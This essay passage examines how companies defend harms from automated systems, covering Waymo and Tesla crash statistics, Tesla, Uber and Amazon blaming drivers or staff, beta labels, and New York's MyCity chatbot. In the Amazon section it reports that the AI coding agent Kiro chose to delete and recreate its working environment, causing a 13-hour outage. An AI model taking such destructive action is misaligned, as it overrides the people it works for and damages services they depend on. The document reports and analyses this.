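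Koopman pointed out that robotaxis often have no one on board who could be hurt. About half of Waymo's mileage in California has no passenger, and the other half often has one. On his assumptions, a robotaxi carries an average of half a person and a taxi, counting its driver, one and a half, so there would be a third as much harm to robotaxi occupants even if both crashed equally often. Waymo's best reply is its data on airbags, which fire whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle were 82% fewer, the same reduction as for injury crashes, so empty seats can explain only a small part of the gap.

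Liu and Koopman also questioned adding up miles across software versions, since an update could suddenly make the cars more dangerous. Koopman wants companies to reset the count after each major update. Waymo answers that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research and that splitting the miles leaves too few for a firm result. Both points are fair, so the published average describes past software better than the current version.

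Overall benefit is hardest to show for deaths. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. That is one every 64 million miles, worse than the average American driver's one in about 80 million. But two deaths give a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the average driver's rate, so this comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's in 2016, although Tesla's favored the company. Raifman, Koopman and Waymo's head of safety research all agreed that the mileage was too low for a conclusion. The 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation assume a fleet with no deaths, and the requirement rises to about 580 million with two.

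A New York study went wrong in the same way in July 2026. Open Plans' *NEW STUDY* announced a report, written with researchers at Hunter College, which argued that robotaxis would replace professional drivers and that the city's for-hire drivers were 14 times safer than its average motorist. The report put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes at 1.5 times that of the for-hire drivers, but the Waymo rate was based on only three crashes. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes one in which a Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. Excluding such crashes would be fair only if the comparison also excluded crashes in which the human drivers were blameless. In August the researchers retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen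 (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*.

Their question was still a good one, because the relevant alternative to a robotaxi is whoever would otherwise have driven the passenger, often a professional. Waymo says that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data needed for that comparison. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, texting or asleep, so Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) called the human record an unlivable standard. Teoh and colleagues likewise warned that beating it does not make a deployment safe.

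### A modelled driver in Santa Monica

A fleet average can't show whether a car performed well in a particular crash. After one of Waymo's cars hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, the company's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) therefore compared the car with a human driver in the same situation. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, whereas the car hit her at under 6 mph.

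The benchmark is demanding because Waymo's model driver is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard, which many real drivers are not. The difference in speed also matters a great deal, since a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy it has at 6 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick braking probably spared the girl a worse injury. However, peer review covered only the model, not this use of it.

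The larger limitation is that the comparison is with a human driver "in this same situation", which appears to mean at the same place and the same 17 mph when the girl came into view. It therefore leaves out the choice of speed. By a rough calculation, slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes the same distance as stopping from about 16, if the car brakes equally hard. Had the car been going 15 mph and braked that hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her.

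According to the NTSB, the speed limit rose from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet before the point of impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had therefore probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible but uncertain. A car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph, but this one had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

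Waymo's model cannot show whether a careful local driver would have crept past a queue of cars letting children out or driven at 25 mph like everyone else. The company's statement nevertheless calls the outcome "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system. Waymo thus used a child's injury as evidence for its product before either federal investigation had begun to assess the car's approach.

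### Small shares of very large numbers

A company can report the same risk to its users as a small percentage or a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) appeared on 27 October 2025, two months after the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued the company over his suicide. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it called conversations that raise such safety concerns "extremely rare". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number at 1.2 million people a week. An estimated 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

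Both descriptions are accurate. The percentage helps in guessing what a typical user is doing, and the count helps in deciding how many trained staff, hotline links and tests the product needs. An engineer who heard only "extremely rare" might give the problem low priority.

The 1.2 million are people OpenAI counted as showing signs of distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Any user base as large as ChatGPT's will include many people in distress, and OpenAI's detection system deliberately accepts some false alarms so as to miss fewer real cases. The figure is an estimate of how many people are at risk. Measuring harm would require the number of people whom the chatbot's answers made worse, which OpenAI did not publish.

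OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory answers in conversations about self-harm and suicide had fallen by an estimated 65%, but did not give the rate from which they fell. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would not give a reliable count of bad answers each week, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true number could be far smaller than the roughly 108,000 that this calculation produces. OpenAI can estimate it much better than anyone else, but its post does not give readers enough information to do so.

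The post also does not compare ChatGPT with what these users would have done without it. Some would have talked to a friend or called a helpline, and others would have told nobody. Whether ChatGPT does less harm than these alternatives depends on how many users are in each group, which a percentage of weekly users cannot show.

### Whether a good record answers for one harm

Even if every figure above is correct, statistics about overall benefit do not explain a particular incident. A hospital with the lowest death rate in the country may still take the wrong patient into surgery, and its death rate would not explain the mistake. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, expects a thorough analysis of the causes and a plan to prevent a repeat within 45 business days of the hospital learning of such an event, however good its overall record.

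Analyzing an incident reveals errors that don't show up in averages. Mark Chassin and Elise Becher (2002) studied a case where staff began an invasive heart procedure on a woman they had mistaken for another patient with a similar name. They found at least 17 separate errors, none of which would have caused the mix-up alone. Most of those errors could have continued for years in a hospital with excellent mortality figures.

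An average also doesn't show who is harmed. A self-driving system could reduce total injuries by making its passengers much safer while creating a new danger for children near schools, who, unlike the passengers, had no choice about using it. When a company responds to an injured person by citing how many people its cars have spared from injury, it defends the product to the public without answering that person's question about why this car did what it did.

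Defenders of such statistics make a serious case that someone must also decide whether the system stays on the road, and that the average is the right evidence for that decision, while a single crash is a poor guide. Teoh and colleagues recall that one crash at Uber in 2018 and one at Cruise in 2023 were each enough to damage public confidence and end a driverless programme. If regulators stopped every system after its first terrible crash, leaving the driving to humans, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, more people would die. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents work by Kalra and David Groves (2017), who modelled this choice and found that allowing cars only slightly better than the average driver would usually save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

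That is a good argument for a regulator if the figures are accurate and measure the right thing. Zipper notes that cheap, pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel more, so deaths per mile could fall while deaths per person do not. On Waymo's injury figures, crashes would still go down as long as about a fifth of its miles replaced miles that people would have driven. Trips that replace a bus ride or a walk work against that reduction because they add car miles.

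The argument does not apply to individual incidents, because a company rarely has to choose between running a system unchanged and scrapping it. It can keep its cars on the road, report good average results, and still explain and repair a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses, even though its rate of serious-injury crashes was, by its own count, more than 90% below the human rate.

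## Blaming the driver or operator

A fleet's record does not explain why one particular crash happened. When a human was at the controls, the company often explains it by what that person did wrong. Such a statement can contain three claims, which companies tend to run together:

- The person's conduct was a cause of the harm.
- The person was at fault.
- The company was not at fault.

Vehicle logs can establish the cause, and a driver who was looking at a phone is plainly at fault. The company needs separate evidence to show that it was not also at fault, since several parties can be at fault for the same harm. If a pharmacist grabs the wrong bottle because two drugs come in nearly identical packaging, both the pharmacist and whoever approved the packaging made a mistake.

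People who blame the company as well as the user usually argue that the misuse was foreseeable. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), a court filing in support of Tesla, one Florida test for a defective product is whether it was less safe than ordinary buyers expect in any reasonably foreseeable use, not only the intended one. A carmaker therefore can't win every case by showing that the driver ignored the manual. But makers don't have to prevent all the misuse they can predict, since that rule would make it impossible to sell products such as kitchen knives. Florida's other test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk.

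In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how human operators can take too much of the blame when automated systems fail. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human, who often had little control over what the system did. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly by hand. The term applies only when the blame is out of proportion to the person's control, so it doesn't cover every driver a company blames.

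### Walter Huang's warnings

Bloomberg's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) quotes Tesla's successive statements about the crash that killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, in Mountain View on 23 March 2018. On 27 March, before it had recovered the car's logs, Tesla attributed the severity of the crash to a damaged highway barrier. On 30 March it acknowledged that Autopilot had been on. According to the Los Angeles Times, it added that Huang had had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier.

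On 10 April Tesla went further, saying Huang had told his family that Autopilot was unreliable at that exact spot, yet had used it there. It wrote that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was if he was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Tesla denied any moral or legal liability.

The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation two days later. As a party, Tesla had agreed not to publish findings. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, had phoned Elon Musk on 6 April about an earlier release, and Musk had asked for Tesla to remain a party. In its letter to Musk, the NTSB (2018) objected that the new statement was incomplete and speculated about the cause. KTVU's *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party* quotes the board telling the press that such releases often lead to "incorrect assumptions about the probable cause of a crash".

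Tesla insisted that it had chosen to withdraw because the agreement barred it from releasing information for more than a year. Its complaint about delay has some merit, since the board took 23 months to finish and other owners were using Autopilot in the meantime. But Tesla's statement of 10 April was mostly about Huang's actions, when those owners most needed to know what Autopilot had done.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) gave the remaining details. Almost six seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left out of its lane and into the gore, the triangle of pavement between a highway and its exit ramp. Tesla's engineers thought it had probably lost track of a worn lane line or followed a stronger one. Two seconds later, no longer following another car, Autopilot began accelerating from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that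 Huang had set. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not come on because Tesla had not designed them to recognise a highway barrier, and NHTSA did not require it to. The car hit the barrier at 71 mph.

| Tesla, March and April 2018 | NTSB, February 2020 |
|---|---|
| The damaged barrier made the crash worse | Huang would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it |
| Huang was not paying attention | He was probably playing a game on his phone, and he neither braked nor steered |
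| The car had given multiple warnings | It gave none as it left the lane |
| Inattention was the only possible explanation | Autopilot's steering and Huang's inattention together caused the crash |

Tesla was right about the barrier and about Huang's attention. The car had also warned Huang, but more than 15 minutes before the crash, as Fortune (2018) had reported from the board's preliminary findings. Those warnings were about keeping his hands on the wheel, so they could not have alerted him that the car was heading for a barrier.

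Huang's complaint about that stretch of road supports both Tesla's case against him and the case against Tesla. Someone who knows the car swerves there should not be playing a game while driving through it. But investigators found two earlier swerves in the logs, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place. Both times Huang had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. After the second he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". So the same software fault seems to have occurred three times in under a month, and Tesla cited only Huang's knowledge of it.

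The board listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars using its reports in suits for damages. ABC7 News' *Driver in 2018 fatal Mountain View Tesla crash was playing video game* reported that the board criticised Huang, Tesla, two state agencies, phone makers and federal regulators at the final hearing. Huang's family sued Tesla, which settled for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before the trial, and no court has ruled on how much of the fault was Tesla's.

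### When the operator works for the company

A company that tests automated cars employs the person behind the wheel, so blaming that person still leaves the blame inside the company. After one of its self-driving cars ran a red light in San Francisco in December 2016, Uber attributed the incident to human error and suspended the driver. Two months later the New York Times, citing internal documents and two employees, reported that the car had been driving itself and had failed to recognise the light.

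On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber offered condolences, suspended testing and settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. It had little need to blame the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, because police soon released video of her looking down just before the impact. The NTSB later reported that she had been streaming a television show on her phone for the entire trip.

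The board's 2019 report on the crash named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the self-driving system was on. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers seldom reviewed the camera footage of its operators. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture.

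Of the two parties, only the operator, Vasquez, received a criminal sentence. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The decision not to prosecute Uber does not show that the company behaved well, because the standard of proof is high and it is hard to prove that an organisation had a criminal state of mind.

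Elish's term only partly describes this outcome. Vasquez could have braked at any time, and she chose to watch a show. But Uber had her sit alone and watch a machine that rarely needed help, a job people do badly, and it had the means to notice that she was doing it badly.

Amazon blamed one of its own staff in a much milder case. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a cost-tracking service at Amazon's cloud division had gone down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said an engineer's account had broader permissions than it should have, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The outage affected one service in one region, well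 short of a serious incident.

Amazon has a point about permissions, because an agent can't delete what it has no access to. But Amazon developed and deployed Kiro, employed the user and controlled the permissions, so blaming "user error" only moved the blame from one part of the company to another. Amazon's reply also doesn't address whether an engineer with the same access would have chosen to delete everything. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible correction to its procedures.

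### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the SUV with her.

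McGee admitted that he had been driving unsafely, and he settled with the victims separately. Tesla argued that he was entirely to blame, because the law and the owner's manual both require the driver to stay in control. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom declined to end the case on that ground. She wrote that his admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the claims about the car's design and warnings go to a jury.

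The case also involved a long dispute over crash data. In April 2018 Musk had defended the disclosures about Huang by tweeting that "Tesla releases critical crash data affecting public safety immediately & always will". When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally sends the company a file of relevant data, called a snapshot, which Tesla can turn into a video of what the car detected and planned to do. The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla handed over camera footage and some logs but maintained that it had never received the full snapshot.

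In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched its index for the car's two identifying codes, found neither, and reasonably concluded that the car had sent nothing. The plaintiffs argued that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the file. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's central copy. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering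 the data. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" and said the data helped its case because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

The recovered video helps Tesla less than Smith suggested. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in less than two seconds. A hard stop from that speed takes roughly 150 feet on a dry road, so a computer that braked at once might just have stopped in time, but a driver who needed a second and a half to respond to an alarm could not have. The best evidence that an attentive driver could have stopped is the stop sign and the flashing light, and Tesla did not need the snapshot to prove they were there. In Tesla's favor, McGee was pressing the accelerator, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues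 overrode the car's safety features.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and, by implication, left the other 67% to McGee. Total compensatory damages were about $129 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors evidently accepted that McGee was mostly at fault but rejected Tesla's claim that it was not at fault at all. The jurors had also heard about the missing data, so the split can't be read as a judgement on Autopilot alone. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly.

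Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* had suggested that jurors might blame a product's designers more readily than its flawed users. Experiments by Awad, Levine and colleagues pointed the other way. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) describes how they asked people about imaginary cases in which a car with a main driver and a backup driver, each either human or machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may underreact to faulty automation, so relying on juries to set safety standards could leave these cars underregulated.

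The jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla, which fits that pattern, though one verdict can't confirm it. The punitive damages fit it less well, because they made Tesla's bill far larger than the roughly $86 million corresponding to McGee's share. Participants in the experiments also knew from the start that the machine had erred, while the Miami plaintiffs had to prove it, and without the hacker they would have had much less evidence to show the jury.

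Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that the attorneys general of those three states asked the court in July to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. They want the punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory damages that Tesla itself owes, or about $128 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, so the punitive damages exceed the limit only if the court counts Tesla's share alone.

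### A crash in Spring, Texas

In some cases the driver was the whole explanation. On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential street in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and burned, killing two men. Investigators at the scene told KHOU, a Houston television station, that they were "100 percent certain" nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the story that the car had driven itself spread around the world. Two days after the crash, Musk tweeted that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been on, and that it could not have steered on a street without lane lines.

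The NTSB's preliminary report (2021) drew no conclusion about the cause. But when investigators tested a similar car at the site, they could turn on the cruise control but not the lane-keeping, which supported Musk's second point. In 2023 the board concluded that the owner had been driving after all. Police had found his body in the back, where he had probably moved after the crash. The board attributed the crash to his speed and loss of control while impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The car had reached 67 mph in the seconds before it hit the tree.

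Musk's tweet holds up well, but the officers at the scene spoke too soon. Musk limited his claim to the data recovered by then and gave a reason that anyone could check by looking at the street. An investigator with access to the evidence later confirmed his claim. Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot was not an issue because there was no sign that Autopilot had influenced what the driver did.

### Warned adults and inviting designs

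Tesla's best argument for blaming the driver applies to cases like Huang's and McGee's, in which Autopilot was on. Both men were adults who had been told to pay attention, and Huang knew where the system failed. People also neglect the road in cars with no automation. The NTSB cites an estimate that nearly one American driver in ten was using a phone at any given daylight moment in 2018. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that if a carmaker must pay whenever a reckless driver ignores clear instructions, it becomes the insurer of every driver and has less reason to offer features that help everyone else. OpenAI has used a version of the argument, blaming a 16-year-old's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT.

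The reply is that Autopilot made it easier and more tempting for these drivers to look away. Decades of research reviewed by the NTSB show that people are poor at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and that they watch it less the more reliable it seems. Tesla judged drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, which gives little indication of where they are looking. On Huang's last drive, the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for about a third of the time that Autopilot was on.

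By 2019 Tesla had reason to expect crashes like these. After Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla drove under a truck on Autopilot, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. The other five replied. Tesla did not, but it told investigators that the limits did not apply to a system like Autopilot, because the driver decides where it is safe to use. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in Florida in much the same way. By April 2024 NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role.

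Tesla is to blame for foreseeable misuse only if it also had a reasonable way to prevent it. One proposed fix, a shorter limit on driving without hands on the wheel, might not have saved Huang. European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds, and Tesla's cars there complied, while its American cars had at one time allowed more than three minutes. Huang's hands were off the wheel for only about six seconds before he died, so the European limit would not have triggered a warning in time. It might have kept him more alert during the previous 19 minutes, but nobody can know that.

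Tracking the driver's eyes is a better candidate. The Chamber stresses that camera monitoring was not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented McGee's crash, and that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would have made cars brake for things that weren't there. Such braking does involve a real trade-off. But Cadillac was already selling a car in 2018 with a camera that tracked the driver's head position, so the technology existed even if it was rare.

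The claim that no car would have stopped McGee also assumes that he would have behaved the same way in any car. He testified that he was relying on Autopilot. If it had refused to run on a road with stop signs, he would have been driving an ordinary car and might have left the phone on the floor, or he might have reached for it anyway, as many drivers do. Tesla's share of the fault depends mostly on which he would have done. Logs can't show that, and his own testimony is not neutral evidence, since it shifts some of the blame to Tesla.

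In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger controls and alerts, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, after crashes in cars that had already received it.

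## Beta labels and warnings

A company can also prepare its defence before anything goes wrong by telling users that the product isn't finished. Software firms call such a version a beta, meaning that it works well enough for outsiders to try but its makers still expect to find faults. After Joshua Brown's death in 2016, Tesla stressed in a statement reproduced by Traffic Technology Today that Autopilot was off by default, and that drivers had to acknowledge it was "new technology and still in a public beta phase" before they could turn it on. In the acknowledgement box, Tesla also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to "maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle".

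The word "beta" lowers expectations, so people forgive more faults. It also gives legal notice, which the company can later cite in court, and signals a staged release, in which a limited group uses the product while the company fixes the faults they find. These purposes can conflict, because a company running a real trial wants users to know which faults to look for, while a company that only wants legal protection does better with a vague sentence that covers every fault.

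A company can use a beta label to argue that the user knew the product was unfinished, accepted the risk by using it anyway, and is therefore responsible for the harm. Only the first of these claims is easy to prove.

### What the driver agreed to

Tesla can cite the box drivers had to tick before using Autopilot, but a person can know that a product is unfinished without knowing how it fails. In American law, the traditional defence of assumption of risk requires that the person understood the particular danger and chose to face it. Brown had agreed that Autopilot was new, which doesn't establish that he knew it might not brake for a truck crossing his path. The owner's manual was a better warning than the beta label because it listed situations the system handled badly.

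Tesla's case is stronger against Walter Huang, who knew that Autopilot swerved at the spot where he died. But he had learned that from driving there, not from the beta label.

Other drivers had noticed something similar. Splinter's *One of Tesla's beta testers has died* quotes one who found that Autosteer could follow a line into an exit at 70 mph on a Texas highway, and would crash unless the driver corrected it at once. Reports like this are the best argument for a public beta, because rare faults may take millions of miles to appear and customers drive far more than any test team. A commentary from the University of Waterloo describes Tesla's strategy as marketing features early, gathering data and improving them on the fly, "with customers as the guinea pigs". But a customer's discovery protects other people only if the company fixes the fault or warns them about it. Two years later,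 Huang's car steered out of its lane towards an exit ramp at about the same speed. The road and the software were different, so it may not have been the same fault.

A maker can still be responsible for harm to a user who fully understood the danger. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, wrote in 1998 that a warning is no substitute for a safer design where one is reasonably available. Otherwise, a firm could avoid responsibility for selling a saw without a guard by printing "no guard" on the box.

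### Whether the warnings worked

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot compared Tesla's warnings with what drivers did. For *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency analysed 956 crashes and excluded 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three types. After Tesla's recall in December 2023, NHTSA found 20 more crashes of the same types in cars that already had the fix.

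| Type of crash | Before the recall | In cars with the fix, by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something ahead; before the recall, NHTSA judged that an attentive driver had time to react | 211 | 9 |
| The car left the road or lost control on a slippery surface | 145 | 6 |
| The driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 5 |

NHTSA concluded from the 211 collisions that Autopilot encouraged confidence because it was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, while its checks on the driver were weak. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. The collisions also support Tesla's view that its drivers weren't paying attention, but the company wrote in its recall filing that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

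The 111 accidental cancellations raise another problem with the warnings. Turning the wheel could switch off the automated steering while the cruise control held the car's speed, so a driver who followed the instruction to keep both hands on the wheel could cancel the steering without noticing.

Tesla's remedy was mostly stronger warnings. It enlarged the alerts on some models, tightened the attention checks near traffic lights and just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and suspended repeat offenders for a week. It also added a setting that shut off all of Autopilot if a driver cancelled it by accident, so that the car would slow noticeably.

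NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the agency's doubts about the company's software fix. On cars already on the road, the new setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. NHTSA also asked for the weekly mileage with and without the fix, because twenty crashes among some two million cars can't show whether it reduced the crash rate.

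### People who never saw the label

Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, the bystanders in the Key Largo crash, had not agreed to any beta terms. A beta label can at most help divide responsibility between the company and the driver, because pedestrians and other road users have not accepted the software's risks.

A beta label also doesn't limit how many people a company exposes to a product, or for how long. Google kept the label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, with little harm to anyone. Tesla began with a staged release of Full Self-Driving Beta, which also steers on city streets. It gave the software to a small group of customers in October 2020 and added people gradually, for a time choosing them by a score for careful driving. In November 2022 it dropped these limits but kept the label, opening the software to every North American customer who had paid for it. About 363,000 cars had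 it by February 2023, when Tesla recalled it because it could break traffic laws at junctions.

In 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the name of its Full Self-Driving software. The new word describes the driver's job more accurately, but it no longer implies that Tesla has work left to do. It leaves all the remaining work to the driver indefinitely.

### When the product's name contradicts the warning

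Tesla kept the name "Full Self-Driving". According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 the company also advertised that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". No Tesla with the system could drive itself then or when the department ruled. The advertisement conflicted with the warning, so buyers who read both had to decide which to believe.

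The DMV accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023. *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that the company said the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech. The delay didn't make the names more accurate, though Tesla's complaint about it is fair.

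After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings that December, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would be no suspension.

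Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla had gone further in January by discontinuing Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which steered owners towards Full Self-Driving at $99 a month. The ruling thus removed one misleading name but may have sent customers to a product with a bolder one.

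Tesla complied with the DMV's order but is also contesting the finding in a Los Angeles lawsuit, where it calls the order "deeply flawed", Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla argues that the department never proved that consumers were confused. The DMV's case concerned wording, and the department did not have to show that a misled driver had crashed. The safety gap NHTSA found is separate evidence that drivers expected too much, but that investigation covered Autopilot, not Full Self-Driving.

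Buyers who sued over the advertising have had a harder time. They object to Tesla's claim that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In April 2026 Elon Musk conceded that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 lacked that hardware, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Software updates alone therefore cannot turn the beta in those cars into full self-driving.

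In October, however, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the buyers could not sue as a class because they could not show that all of them had seen the claim. The ruling did not decide whether the advertising was false, and the case is still pending, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

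The decision shows an imbalance between warnings and advertising. Tesla can assume that owners saw the warning because it made the warning a condition of using the software, but each buyer must prove having read the promise on Tesla's website.

Clearer names were available. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April and said that a car using it "is not self-driving". Tesla still uses the old name in the United States. In its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) for investors, Tesla put the correction in a footnote: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous".

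### New York's MyCity chatbot

Public bodies use beta labels too. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about regulations. In March 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three are generally illegal in New York.

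The city left the chatbot online with a notice that it was a beta product, that its answers might be inaccurate or incomplete, and that users should not treat them as legal advice. Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but argued that a tool has to go into real use before anyone can fix its problems.

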